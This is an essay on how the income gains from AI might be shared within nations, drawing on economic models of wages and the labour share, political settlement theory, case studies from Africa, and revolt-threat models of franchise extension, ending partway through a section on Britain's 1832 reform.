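# Elite bargains and whether the gains from AI are broadly shared within nations

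## The gains from AI and the ways they can reach the public

Artificial intelligence raises a country's income when it lets the same people and machines produce more, or produce better things at the same cost. Markets divide the added income through prices and wages, which depend on what kinds of work the technology makes scarce or plentiful. Political decisions then change that division through taxes, public spending, property law and the regulation of firms.

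Three groups take part in that politics. AI owners are the founders, shareholders and executives who control AI developers, chip makers and data centres. State officials make public decisions and carry them out. The public is everyone else, in their roles as workers, voters, consumers and residents. The most influential owners and officials belong to the elite, the few people whose control of money, office, force or organisations lets them shape national decisions. An elite bargain is an understanding among these people about who governs and who gets which benefits.

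Companies disagree among themselves, and so do officials. A chip maker's revenue is an AI developer's cost, and the two may also disagree about taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats AI software and the hardware it runs on as separate inputs. Software can be copied instantly onto existing machines, but new machines take time to build. So if AI comes to perform every essential task, hardware becomes the bottleneck, and in the paper's model its share of income rises towards one while software's share falls towards zero. A tax on data centres would then keep raising revenue, but a tax on the use of AI models would not. Among officials, a finance ministry looks for revenue, a defence ministry for a strong national developer, and a mayor for construction jobs.

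*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) sorts workers by their relation to AI instead of by schooling. Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can take over, such as customer service, routine coding or translation. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI. Final goods-specific workers, such as doctors and teachers, use AI in their jobs without building it or competing with it. AI moves the pay of these groups in different directions, so they have little reason to want the same policy.

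### What sharing would cost

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines, patents and firms. Average pay equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so pay can rise while the share falls if output per worker grows enough to outweigh the fall.

Rent is income above what was needed to attract the work or investment. If investors would have built a data centre for a return of 10% and it earns 40%, the other 30 points are rent. In principle, a state can take rent without losing the data centre, but nobody knows exactly how much of a return is rent, because investors who might have lost everything will want a high return on the projects that succeed.

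Gains from AI are broadly shared in a weak sense if most households end up better off than before, and in a strong sense if their incomes grow at least as fast as the average. The gap between the two is large. In a hypothetical economy that illustrates it, AI raises output from 100 to 150 while the labour share falls from 60% to 30%. The last column extends the example to an output of 300 and a labour share of 10%.

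| | Before AI | After AI | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Wages | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 105 | 270 |
| Transfer that restores wage income of 60 | none | 15 (14% of owners' income) | 30 (11%) |
| Transfer that keeps workers at 60% of output | none | 45 (43%) | 150 (56%) |

Output grows by half, from 100 to 150, but wages fall by a quarter, from 60 to 45, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 105. Transferring 15 from owners to workers would make up the lost wages, and any larger transfer would share the gains in the weak sense. Sharing them in the strong sense takes a transfer of 45, which would still leave the owners with 60, a rise of half that matches the growth in output.

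The arithmetic treats workers as one group, so many households could be worse off even with a total of 60. It also assumes that the transfer does not shrink output. The percentages are on top of the tax owners already pay, and the same income must also cover replacing worn-out machines. A levy of 14% might fit within the rent, but it is much less certain that a levy of 43% would.

The last column shows that as AI improves, the weak promise gets cheaper to keep and the strong one gets more expensive. Jackson and Kanik reach the same result in a full model of wages and production. Keeping workers whom AI can replace at their old level of consumption requires a tax rate on the winners that rises at first and can later fall. Letting every worker share equally in the growth requires a rate that keeps rising for as long as AI keeps displacing people.

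### The American labour share

The labour share in the United States has fallen by far less than half, but it is at a record low. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series covers businesses outside farming and starts in 1947. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is now 53.7%, revised down from the preliminary 54.1% reported by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website.

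A broader measure shows the same trend. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That makes 2026 likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. This measure covers the whole economy, including government, and counts only employees, so its level is not comparable with the 52.8%.

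Most of the fall came too early for AI to have caused it. The business series has mostly moved between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the drop from 63.9% happened more than a decade before chatbots reached the public. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports a fall from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Its levels do not match the business series, which never went above 66.2%, but the direction is the same. The paper lists the leading explanations as technology, globalisation, more concentrated markets, weaker unions and demographic change. Economists have not agreed on how much each contributed.

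Evidence of AI's economic effects over the last few years is thin. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as only one possible cause of recent gains, alongside general efficiency and a better allocation of workers. There has been no mass joblessness. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although employment did not grow, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). For Europe, Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others, which found that AI development lowers the labour share across regions. AI may be adding to a long-running decline in the labour share, but nobody has established by how much in the United States.

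Workers' share of income can fall even while their pay rises. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, American output per hour grew 2.9% and real hourly compensation grew 1.4%, according to preliminary figures. This is roughly sharing in the weak sense but not the strong one.

Autor and Kausik argue that a lower labour share has helped workers. Automation reduces labour's share of output but makes each hour of work more productive, and they estimate that the second effect is larger at the amounts of capital per worker that rich countries now have. In American data from 1954 to 2019, a 1% fall in the labour share is associated with average wages about 2.4% higher, and the falling share accounts for roughly 16% of real wage growth. Because the share fell by only about 0.1% a year over that period, the estimate is a poor guide to the effects of a sudden halving. It also concerns average wages,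 so some workers can lose, and it assumes competition. If the share falls because firms with market power extract rents, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too, since no productivity gain offsets the loss.

### Five channels

The gains can reach people as cheaper or better goods. Where several developers sell similar models, each has to price close to cost. The firms that buy the models also face competitors, so they pass part of the saving on to households. This requires no new law and reaches people without jobs, but it does little for families who spend most of their money on rent. It may also be less secure than it looks, because Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are keeping prices low for now in order to grow quickly.

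Wages are the second channel. Like the first, it can work through competition alone, when employers bid against each other for people whose work AI has made more valuable. People whose work AI does more cheaply don't gain this way. Growiec and colleagues expect workers who do essential tasks that are hard to automate to gain, while workers in fully automatable jobs earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the work.

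Taxes that fund transfers and public services are the obvious way to reach people who don't gain through prices or wages, and they require a political bargain. The effect of a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, on inequality depends on how it is funded. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, it reduces inequality when a tax on capital or on AI pays for it. The payment also has to grow with the economy, or it eventually becomes too small to matter, and they expect owners of capital to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than output. Such a payment could still satisfy the weak sense of sharing for a long time while falling further short of the strong sense. Capital can move abroad, which limits how much tax one country can collect. No country has yet made a universal basic income permanent.

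Owning shares in AI companies could spare the public that yearly fight over the rate, because shareholders gain automatically when the companies' value rises. Anyone with savings can buy shares in a listed company without political approval, but few households have enough savings to gain much this way. The richest tenth of American households hold about 90% of equities and mutual funds and the bottom half about 1%, according to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, by Delilah Rothenberg of the Predistribution Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider ownership. Growiec and colleagues give Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock, on a scale from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything.

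Spreading ownership to people without savings therefore requires a political decision. Under universal basic capital, everyone receives a right to part of the income from capital, for instance through a public fund to which large firms must give some of their shares. Growiec and colleagues prefer this to taxing capital and paying out the proceeds, because the payments adjust automatically as the capital stock changes and owners have less to gain from hiding assets. They add that people must not be able to sell their holdings, or the rich will end up owning the shares again. The closest existing parallel is Norway's oil fund, which Autor and Kausik mention as a case of a resource-rich democracy investing for most of its citizens. Public stakes in AI companies have since become part of the bargaining in the United States.

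The last channel is political bargaining at the local level. A data centre needs land, electricity and permits, and a town that can refuse them can ask for something in return, such as local taxes, cheaper power or a community fund. Rothenberg, writing as an advocate, proposes that host communities receive equity, as executives do, and that driverless taxi operators pay a share of fares into a trust for displaced drivers as a condition of their permits. This channel is limited because it reaches only people who live nearby, and because a town probably has the most bargaining power before construction starts.

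### One AI supplier or many

Prices and wages can spread gains without politics only if AI suppliers compete. Jackson and Kanik model what changes when suppliers do not compete. In their model, one sector makes AI using complementary and substitutable workers, and another makes everything else using AI, both of those kinds of worker and a third kind. AI has no effect until it passes a minimum level of productivity. Firms then go through a transition in which they use both AI and substitutable workers for the same tasks.

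During the transition, a firm will pay a substitutable worker no more than the price of the AI that does the same job. Under competition, that price equals the cost of making the AI, which falls as AI production becomes more efficient. So the real wages of substitutable workers fall even though total output is rising. The pay of complementary workers rises faster than output because other employers must compete with the AI sector for them. The pay of final goods-specific workers rises in step with output.

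These steps imply that the ratio of the top group's wage to the bottom group's, or the complementary wage to the substitutable wage, is (*ΦA*)^(1/*α*), where *A* is the productivity of AI production, *α* is the weight of complementary workers in making AI, and *Φ* is a constant that depends on *α*. If *α* is one half, doubling *A* quadruples this ratio. The ratio does not depend on the number of workers in each group, so in this model retraining a translator as an engineer helps the translator but does not narrow the gap.

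A monopolist charges more for AI and produces less of it than competing firms would. It hires fewer workers who complement AI and displaces fewer workers AI can replace, so wages diverge less. Total output is also lower, and part of it goes to the monopolist as profit. Taxing that profit eventually raises enough to compensate the workers who lose out. Early in the transition, however, their losses grow faster than the profit, so the state also has to tax workers who complement AI.

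Redistribution is likely to be harder in practice than in the model, where people work the same hours whatever the tax and engineers cannot emigrate. AI in the model is also produced with labour alone, without chips or data centres, so under competition its owners earn nothing from owning it. When Growiec and colleagues include hardware, owners receive a large income even without a monopoly, and in reality a handful of firms dominate the market for the most advanced AI models.

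One result holds fairly well despite these simplifications. Before any taxes or transfers, workers whom AI can replace are better off under a monopoly, because it slows the technology that undercuts them. Competition produces enough extra output to leave every group better off, but only if the state moves part of the winners' gains to the people who lost. A customer-service worker who doubts that the state will do this has good reason to prefer a monopoly.

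## Political settlements and the groups rulers have to satisfy

A government that could compensate the people who lose from AI may still choose not to, depending partly on which groups could make trouble for it and how much. Researchers who study poor and conflict-ridden countries have worked on this since the 1990s, because they kept finding that the same policy succeeded in one place and failed in another. Industrial subsidies, for example, helped South Korea grow but did much less for Pakistan. The economist Mushtaq Khan traced such differences to the balance of power between the groups a policy affects. Kelsall, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Political Settlements and Development*, used ideas like his to score 42 countries and compared the scores with the countries' economic growth and health.

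### Bargains, settlements and development bargains

The members of an elite bargain are all powerful people. Their agreement may be a signed pact or an unspoken understanding, and it may last only until the next election.

A political settlement is a lasting fit between the distribution of power in a society and the institutions that distribute benefits. Kelsall and colleagues define it as an ongoing agreement by which the most powerful groups accept a set of institutions because each expects at least a minimally acceptable benefit from them. This agreement ends or prevents civil war and general disorder. A benefit is minimally acceptable if the group would rather take it than fight for more, so a group can be party to a settlement it dislikes.

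Every political settlement includes an elite bargain, but it also covers people outside the elite who could bring the arrangement down. For example, a president who has made deals with the generals, the banks and the regional bosses may still have to buy off the dock workers.

A development bargain is an elite bargain whose members commit themselves to growth and development. The term comes from *Gambling on Development* (2022) by Stefan Dercon, an Oxford economist and former chief economist of Britain's aid ministry. Such a bargain has three features. Its members' commitment to growth, and to the peace that growth needs, is real enough for others to act on. The state uses the capacity it has without attempting more than it can carry out. The people in charge have the political room and technical skill to learn from mistakes and change course. Dercon calls it a gamble because growth may enrich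 people who later push the old elite aside.

A development bargain is hard to recognise before growth arrives, so analysts risk explaining growth by a commitment they have inferred from that growth. Kelsall and colleagues also cite, and partly accept, Catherine O'Rourke's complaint that the wider field's focus on elites has blinded analysts to what people outside the elite do, especially women. The concept also leaves open how income is divided, because the members of a development bargain commit themselves only to growth and could keep that promise while most of the growth went to them.

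### Holding power

What a group gets from a settlement depends largely on its holding power, meaning its ability to inflict losses on others in a conflict and to withstand losses itself. Khan's *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions* (2010) takes the idea from the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. The side that can hold out longer gets the division it prefers.

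Money helps a group hold out, but richer groups don't always hold out longer. Rich people and organisations often have commitments they cannot interrupt for long, and poorer groups may be better at enduring hardship. A factory owner with loans to repay may give in to a strike before the strikers run out of savings. Organisation, numbers and a reputation for having a just cause also add to a group's holding power.

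Some sources of a group's power, such as determination, are hard to observe in advance, and Khan uses this to explain why conflicts happen. If everyone could tell who would win, the loser would concede without a fight. A conflict is likely when a group believes that its share of the benefits no longer matches its power and the other groups won't give way. It ends when they accept a new division, and the fight is often the only good evidence of who is stronger.

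Rulers have to watch rivals outside their coalition and supporters within it. When rivals are strong, rulers plan for the short term because they may lose office before a long investment pays off. Strong supporters can ignore rules that hurt them, which makes the rules hard to enforce. On this account, a ruling coalition carries out long-term policy best when its leaders are strong relative to both groups, though this strength doesn't determine whom the policy benefits.

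### Does a settlement need an agreement?

Khan and Tim Kelsall, who co-wrote the 2022 book, disagree about whether a settlement has to rest on an agreement. Khan (2018), in *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements*, describes Kelsall's version as a "planned order", in which powerful groups set up institutions to share out rents and enforce them together. He calls his own an "interactive order", in which thousands of organisations pursue their own strategies, and a settlement exists if together they produce enough political and economic stability for the society to carry on.

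His main argument is that explaining peace by an agreement takes for granted the hardest thing to explain, which is why groups keep the agreement once they would gain by breaking it. No outside authority exists to enforce it by punishing a country's most powerful groups when they cheat.

Both men use England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 as a test. William of Orange invaded with around 15,000 mercenaries, Parliament passed a Bill of Rights the next year, and the new order limited the monarch's power and shut Catholics out of public life. Khan points out that the Catholics never accepted what looks like a founding agreement and went on fighting, and that the winners were divided among themselves. The Whigs, who broadly represented commerce and the new capitalists, later weakened the landed interests that had backed the Bill of Rights alongside them. Magna Carta had already asserted the principle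 of limiting royal power in 1215, without effect. By 1688 a coalition was strong enough to enforce it, and the Dutch army tipped the balance in its favor.

Kelsall and colleagues answer that an agreement need not be friendly, written or even spoken. In their sense, a beaten army that stops fighting to escape death or prison has agreed. They worry that if the definition did not require agreement, a stalemated war would count as a settlement, and a coral reef, which also has a balance of power, would be hard to exclude. Khan is less troubled by violence. India, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa have had considerable violence for long periods while their institutions stayed recognisable.

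Kelsall's and Khan's positions are closer than their argument suggests, once silent and forced agreements count as agreements. Kelsall's version is easier to use in research because researchers can date when a settlement begins and ends. Khan's objection matters more for how income is shared. If he is right, a promise by AI owners or a finance minister to share the gains can be trusted roughly to the extent that the public could punish them for breaking it.

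### Limited access and extractive institutions

Two better-known theories cover some of the same ground. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast ask how societies stop people with armed followers from fighting each other. They argue that for most of recorded history, societies did this through a limited access order. The powerful kept land, trade and the right to form organisations to themselves. This created rents that war would destroy, so each of them had a reason to keep the peace. In an open access order, anyone who meets general conditions can start a company or a political party, and competition erodes the rents.

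Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), distinguish inclusive from extractive institutions. Inclusive economic institutions protect everyone's property and let people enter any trade on equal terms, while extractive ones move income from the many to a few. Inclusive political institutions spread power widely within a state strong enough to govern. Kelsall and colleagues describe the mechanism, drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier work with Simon Johnson. Some groups hold power under formal rules, and others hold it in practice because they can strike, demonstrate or fight. Groups with power write rules that preserve the resources that made them powerful and block changes that would strengthen a rival. The balance shifts when technology or another economic change gives resources to new people.

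Both theories are mainly about who may take part in the economy, and neither includes equal incomes in its definition of a good order. Both place the United States on the favourable side, yet its labour share is now the lowest since records began. Open access gives households a chance to compete and to defend their interests through votes and courts, but it doesn't guarantee that growth will reach them.

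### Deals among elites and gains for the public

When development agencies call for "inclusive" settlements, they may mean that the leaders of many ethnic groups, regions and parties take part in the bargaining, or that people of every class gain. Zambia and Uganda show how much the two can differ.

The political scientist Stefan Lindemann studied why Zambia, unlike Uganda, had avoided civil war since independence. Zambia's presidents, starting with Kenneth Kaunda, spread cabinet posts, army commands and jobs in state companies across the country's regions and language groups. Uganda's rulers favoured their own regions and purged rivals from the army, and several of the excluded groups took up arms. Lindemann concluded that an inclusive elite bargain had kept the peace in Zambia.

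Incomes can fall where rulers share posts widely among elites and rise where they share them more narrowly. Income per head in Zambia fell for most of the two decades after the copper price dropped in the mid-1970s. Kelsall and colleagues class the country between 1973 and 1991 as a patronage state, which handed out short-term benefits widely in return for support but did little to build new industries. In Uganda, official surveys put 56% of people below the national poverty line in 1992 and about 20% two decades later. Yoweri Museveni governed throughout, with a security elite drawn heavily from his home region in the west, and a war in the north lasted until 2006. Uganda was recovering from a very low point and Zambia was suffering from its dependence on copper, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bargains.

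Kelsall and colleagues measure how far a settlement reaches beyond the elite by its social foundation, the groups that could seriously disrupt the settlement and that rulers therefore win over instead of repressing. Rulers can win a group over with jobs, services, rights, recognition or a shared ideology. The foundation excludes groups that could cause disruption but that rulers mainly repress. It also excludes groups too weak to disrupt anything, even if their members vote for the government.

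South Africa's pact of 1994 brought in nearly every important elite. Under apartheid the white minority had monopolised government. By the late 1980s the country seemed close to civil war, and big business had helped start talks between the ruling National Party and the banned African National Congress (ANC). The resulting understanding gave the black majority political power and the white minority safeguards for its political and especially its economic power. Nelson Mandela's first government included Afrikaner leaders and Zulu nationalists, and had the conditional support of organised business. Established courts and a working civil service made it easier for the old elite to give up control of government, since it could expect the terms to be enforced.

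The social foundation grew from about 14% of the population in the mid-1980s to 38.5% under Mandela, but it was still much smaller than the ANC's following. About 65% of South Africans belonged to the bloc loyal to Mandela, and the experts who scored the country judged that only about half of that bloc had any real power. Under his successor, Thabo Mbeki, they put the share at about 40% of a smaller bloc. The members without real power would stay loyal whatever the ANC did, so its leaders did not need to win them over.

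Public services still improved a great deal. Between 1996 and about 2010, the share of people living in poverty with daily hunger fell from 28% to 11%. Access to electricity rose from 58% to 85%, access to piped water rose from 56% to 91%, and the number of people receiving social grants rose from 2.4 million to 15 million. But inequality stayed very high. Outside the top third, most people were poor and had little chance of moving up, and the economy stagnated after the global financial crisis. This is fairly good evidence of sharing in the weak sense but no evidence of sharing in the strong sense. It also fits the 1994 bargain, in which the old elite kept its property and the new majority got the vote and, through it, services.

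### Four types of settlement

The other dimension Kelsall and colleagues measure is power concentration, or how far the leadership can decide and carry out policy without constant renegotiation among factions. Power can be more concentrated in a democracy than in a dictatorship. On a scale from 0 to 1, India under Jawaharlal Nehru scores 0.69, and Haiti in the early years of François Duvalier's dictatorship scores 0.19. Combining a broad or narrow social foundation with concentrated or dispersed power gives four types of settlement. The examples in the table are extreme cases, and the last row gives the average across all countries and years in the data.

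| Foundation and power | Example | Social foundation (share of population) | Power concentration (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, dispersed | Kenya under Mwai Kibaki, 2006–2007 | 73% | 0.02 |
| Narrow, dispersed | Sudan under Omar al-Bashir, 2014–2018 | 14% | 0.06 |
| Narrow, concentrated | South Africa under apartheid, 1961–1975 | 13% | 0.98 |
| Broad, concentrated | Malaysia under Abdul Razak, 1971–1975 | 64% | 0.81 |
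| Average | | 34% | 0.52 |

In a broad settlement with dispersed power, leaders have to please many groups but cannot ask any of them to make sacrifices. They tend to favour benefits that voters can see soon, such as a new school building, over slower improvements, such as better teaching. Ghana between 2000 and 2018 was a milder case than Kenya. Two parties alternated in office, and each had local organisers who expected jobs and contracts after a victory. Ghana spent heavily on education and maternal health, but the results were poor apart from isolated successes. Its economy grew moderately.

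When rulers have to satisfy only a few groups and power is dispersed, they have little reason to share gains widely and little ability to build anything. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir responded to growing street protests mainly with repression, and rivals in the armed forces removed him in April 2019.

A narrow settlement with concentrated power is the most worrying type for broad sharing, because it can produce fast growth that benefits few people. South Africa's economy grew by more than 5% a year between 1933 and 1973 while living conditions for most of its people were abysmal. Cambodia also grew fast under Hun Sen, and the gains were shared somewhat narrowly. Other rulers of this type, such as Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, plundered their countries. Kelsall and colleagues expect rulers with concentrated power to build up the economy when they have no easy income from natural resources and share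 a fear of a threat to their survival.

In the remaining type, rulers have both a reason to share and the ability to do so. After communal riots in 1969, Malaysia's prime minister Abdul Razak brought rival parties into a national front and adopted a policy meant to end poverty and to break the link between race and economic position. Rwanda after the genocide is a poorer and more repressive example. It has greatly reduced deaths in childbirth, but its schools teach badly. The book's suggested example among rich countries is Sweden in the 1930s.

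Cambodia doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because it spent little on maternal health and still did very well. Across three policy areas in four countries, eight of the twelve cases matched the theory and four matched it in part.

### The test on 42 countries

Kelsall and colleagues then tested the theory more widely, in 42 countries of the Global South from independence or 1960 to 2018. They asked three or four experts on each country to score its politics period by period. They left out periods of all-out civil war and very short-lived regimes.

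The experts divided each population into the leader's loyal supporters, allies who might defect, and opponents. The social foundation is the sum, across the three blocs, of the bloc's share of the population, multiplied by the share of its members who could cause disruption and by a score from 0 to 1 for how far rulers won the bloc over instead of repressing it. If loyal supporters are 40% of the population, half of them could cause disruption, and rulers rely entirely on winning them over (a score of 1), they add 20 percentage points. If wavering allies are 20% of the population, half of them could cause disruption, and their score is 0.75, they add 7.5 points. If opponents are the other 40%, half of them could cause disruption, and their score is 0.5, they add 10 points. The social foundation is then 37.5% of the population.

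The theory is somewhat circular, because a ruler who wins people over with clinics gets a broader foundation, which the theory then uses to explain the clinics. The authors acknowledge this. They repeated the main regressions using a count of everyone in a potentially disruptive group, however rulers treated them, and report that the results held up well.

The regressions use about 1,340 country-year observations to relate each year's scores to growth in income per head and to the change in infant mortality one year later. Country fixed effects remove constant differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history, and year fixed effects remove shocks that hit all countries at once, such as an oil crisis. The regressions also control for democracy, fuel income, foreign aid and the initial level of income or infant mortality.

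Moving from the lowest to the highest value of an index that multiplies the two dimensions is associated with annual growth 5.02 percentage points faster and an annual decline in infant mortality 3.02 points faster. Few countries ever move that far. A difference of one standard deviation, which is closer to a typical gap, is associated with growth about 0.8 points faster, in a sample where average growth was 1.8%.

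Taken separately, power concentration is more firmly linked to growth than a broad social foundation, whose link to growth is statistically weak. Both are linked to infant mortality. Where the social foundation is ten percentage points wider, infant mortality falls about half a point a year faster. Democracy, included as a control, has no visible link to growth but is also associated with faster falls in infant mortality.

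The comparison of the four types is much less certain. Narrow settlements with concentrated power grew fastest, at 1.07 points a year more than broad settlements with dispersed power, and this is the only statistically significant difference between types in the main results. Broad settlements with concentrated power grew 0.44 points faster than those with dispersed power, which could be chance, and the regressions do not directly compare the two concentrated types. Infant mortality fell fastest in broad settlements with concentrated power, but by a margin too small to mean much.

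None of this measures the division of income. Infant mortality can fall because of cheap vaccines and clean water while wages lag far behind profits, as South Africa's record suggests. There is therefore some evidence that a broad foundation causes sharing in the weak sense, but the data don't test whether it does so in the strong sense. Causation may also run the other way, since a boom weakens the opposition and makes a ruling party look united, and the one-year lag only partly guards against this. Experts who know how a country turned out may also remember its leaders as stronger than they were. The survey asked how powerful each bloc would have looked to the leader at the time, which the researchers admit is hard to know.

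### Do rich countries fit?

The sample provides little direct evidence about rich countries. Its countries were chosen mainly for having an income per head below $3,500 in the 1960s, at 2010 prices, and Western Europe, North America and Japan are absent. South Korea is in the data and has since become rich, but one country is not enough for a comparison. Applying the framework to the United States or Germany therefore relies on argument rather than on these data.

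Khan distinguishes sharply between developing and advanced countries. In developing countries, much holding power comes from outside the formal economy, through networks in which patrons trade jobs, land and contracts for loyalty. In advanced countries, it largely follows the incomes people get under formal rules, such as wages, profits and rents. Owners of capital there are powerful because they are rich and because they can slow or withdraw investment when they dislike a policy. Other groups occasionally win significant redistribution, but most conflicts leave the owners' advantage in place.

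Sharing then happens mainly through taxes and subsidies that follow general rules, as in a welfare state. Owners resist such taxes but accept them up to a point, because they too benefit from political stability. A tax aimed at particular owners alarms all of them, since it makes everyone's property less secure. On this reasoning, a special levy on a handful of AI companies would meet more resistance than a general increase in profit tax that raised the same amount.

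If power follows formal income, workers whose share of national income falls also lose some of their means to defend it. But Khan allows that numbers and organisation can also give groups power, and in a democracy numbers count at every election. Kelsall and colleagues count groups that can change the rules by voting as powerful. They describe Britain's welfare state of 1945 and Margaret Thatcher's free-market turn after 1979 as new settlements that came about fairly peacefully. Khan adds that changes in technology and markets can shift power unnoticed for years, until an event such as the collapse of a union movement or the Brexit vote of 2016 reveals the change.

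Part of the framework is weaker in a rich country. Its floor is the lowest level of benefit at which a group would accept the settlement rather than fight, and that floor can be fairly high in a poor state with a weak army. In a rich and stable state, a violent challenge would almost certainly fail, so a group could lose a great deal before it chose to fight. Groups there have to rely on strikes, votes and protest to protect their benefits, instead of the threat of civil war. None of the 42-country results can show how well this works.

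Khan also links how widely property is owned to how widely the law protects people. When many people own productive property, they share an interest in a state that enforces everyone's rights, regardless of who they are. When few do and the rest of the population is very weak, the owners can get their own rights enforced without having to reach an agreement with anyone else. His example is late nineteenth-century Germany, which arguably had a capitalist economy and secure owners but no self-sustaining rule of law for all. Share ownership in the United States today is also highly concentrated, but American households outside the richest tenth have long had the vote and courts that protect them, which Germans of that time had only in part.

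## Fear of revolt and rivalry among elites

Households that own little can defend themselves with the vote, but people who owned a great deal first had to grant it to them. Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote, and no reform could pass without the politicians they elected. One explanation for why elites make concessions is that they fear they would lose more in a revolt. Another is that part of the elite expects to benefit, because bringing in outsiders would weaken a rival or make the government work better. If fear is the main reason, a public that wants a share of a new source of wealth has to pose a threat, whereas if rivalry is, the public may only have to be useful to somebody powerful.

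### When revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) modeled the fear of revolt mathematically in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* The paper is part of the research on how institutions form and affect prosperity for which they and Simon Johnson won the economics prize (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024).

Their imaginary country has a rich elite, which sets the taxes, and a poor majority, which has no vote. The poor can overthrow the elite and take over everything that produces income, but the fighting destroys part of it for good. Call the elite's share of national income *θ* and the share of income that a revolt would destroy *d*. The poor now receive 1 − *θ*, and after a revolt they would receive 1 − *d*. Revolt therefore pays them when

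*θ* > *d*

that is, when the elite's share is larger than the share that revolt would destroy.

Suppose the elite takes 70% of national income and leaves the poor 30%. If a revolt would destroy 50% of national income, the poor would get the remaining 50%, so they would gain by revolting. If it would destroy 80%, they would get only 20% and be poorer even after winning.

Revolt is easier in some years than in others. The poor may lack leaders or organisation for decades and then find them during a war or a slump. The model has quiet years, when a revolt would destroy everything and so nobody attempts one, and dangerous years, when it would destroy only *d*. Each year has the same chance of being dangerous, whatever happened the year before.

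### Why the poor don't believe a promise

When revolt threatens, the elite can calm the poor by taxing itself and giving them the money. But the poor know that nothing obliges the elite to keep paying once the threat has passed.

How much it matters depends on how often the threat of revolt returns. Suppose national income is 100, the elite takes 70, and a revolt would destroy half of national income. Nine people in ten are poor. The state can tax income at no more than 50%, because above that rate people move their wealth into activities it cannot tax. It divides the revenue equally among everyone. At the top rate, the poor keep 15 of their 30 and receive 45 of the 50 collected, for a total of 60. The table gives the steady yearly income equivalent to each prospect the poor face, counting next year's money as worth 5% less than this year's.

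| Prospect for the poor, starting in a dangerous year | Worth per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 30 |
| The elite pays in dangerous years, and one year in five is dangerous | 37 |
| Revolt | 50 |
| The elite pays in dangerous years, and four years in five are dangerous | 54 |
| The poor get the vote | 60 |

If revolt is a threat in one year out of five, the most generous payments the poor can expect are worth 37 to them. A revolt is worth 50, so only extending the vote prevents it. The vote works because the poor are the majority and can set the tax themselves from then on. Extending it cuts the elite's income from 70 to 40 every year, but a revolt would leave them with nothing.

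When four years in five are dangerous, the payments are worth up to 54 and the elite can keep its monopoly of power. In this example, the elite can rely on payments alone once more than about two years in three are dangerous. The public therefore wins the vote if it is only an occasional threat, but gets money without the vote if it is a threat nearly all the time. Well-organised workers can believe a promise of payments because they can soon punish the elite for breaking it.

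Some of the assumptions make revolt look easier than it is. One is that the rebels can deny the spoils to anyone who stays at home, so nobody leaves the fighting to others. Another is that a revolt never fails. If it instead succeeds with probability *p*, and rebels who lose get nothing, revolt pays when *p*(1 − *d*) > 1 − *θ*. If the elite's share is 0.7 and destruction is 0.5, the poor need a better than 60% chance of winning.

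The vote may also be less permanent than in the model, where nobody can take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* cites many Latin American coups in which the military specifically aimed to reduce redistribution.

### Riots and reform in Britain

Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the British reform of 1832, told the House of Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But a politician trying to persuade reluctant colleagues has reason to exaggerate the danger, so his words are weak evidence that fear drove the reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, instead tested whether places where the danger had come close voted differently.

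In the Swing riots, from August 1830 to the spring of 1831, farm labourers across much of southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. England held one general election in the summer of 1830, before most of the riots, and another between April and June 1831. The second was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs and a few Radicals supported and nearly all Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots happened within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared this with the share of seats that reformers won there.

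The reformers' share was about 0.47 percentage points higher for each additional riot nearby, after adjusting for earlier results, patronage, occupations and population. It was about 5 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots (12 or more) than in the quarter with one riot or none. Across England, the reformers' average share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. By this estimate, the riots account for about 5 of those 14 points. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half, but it is closer to two-fifths.

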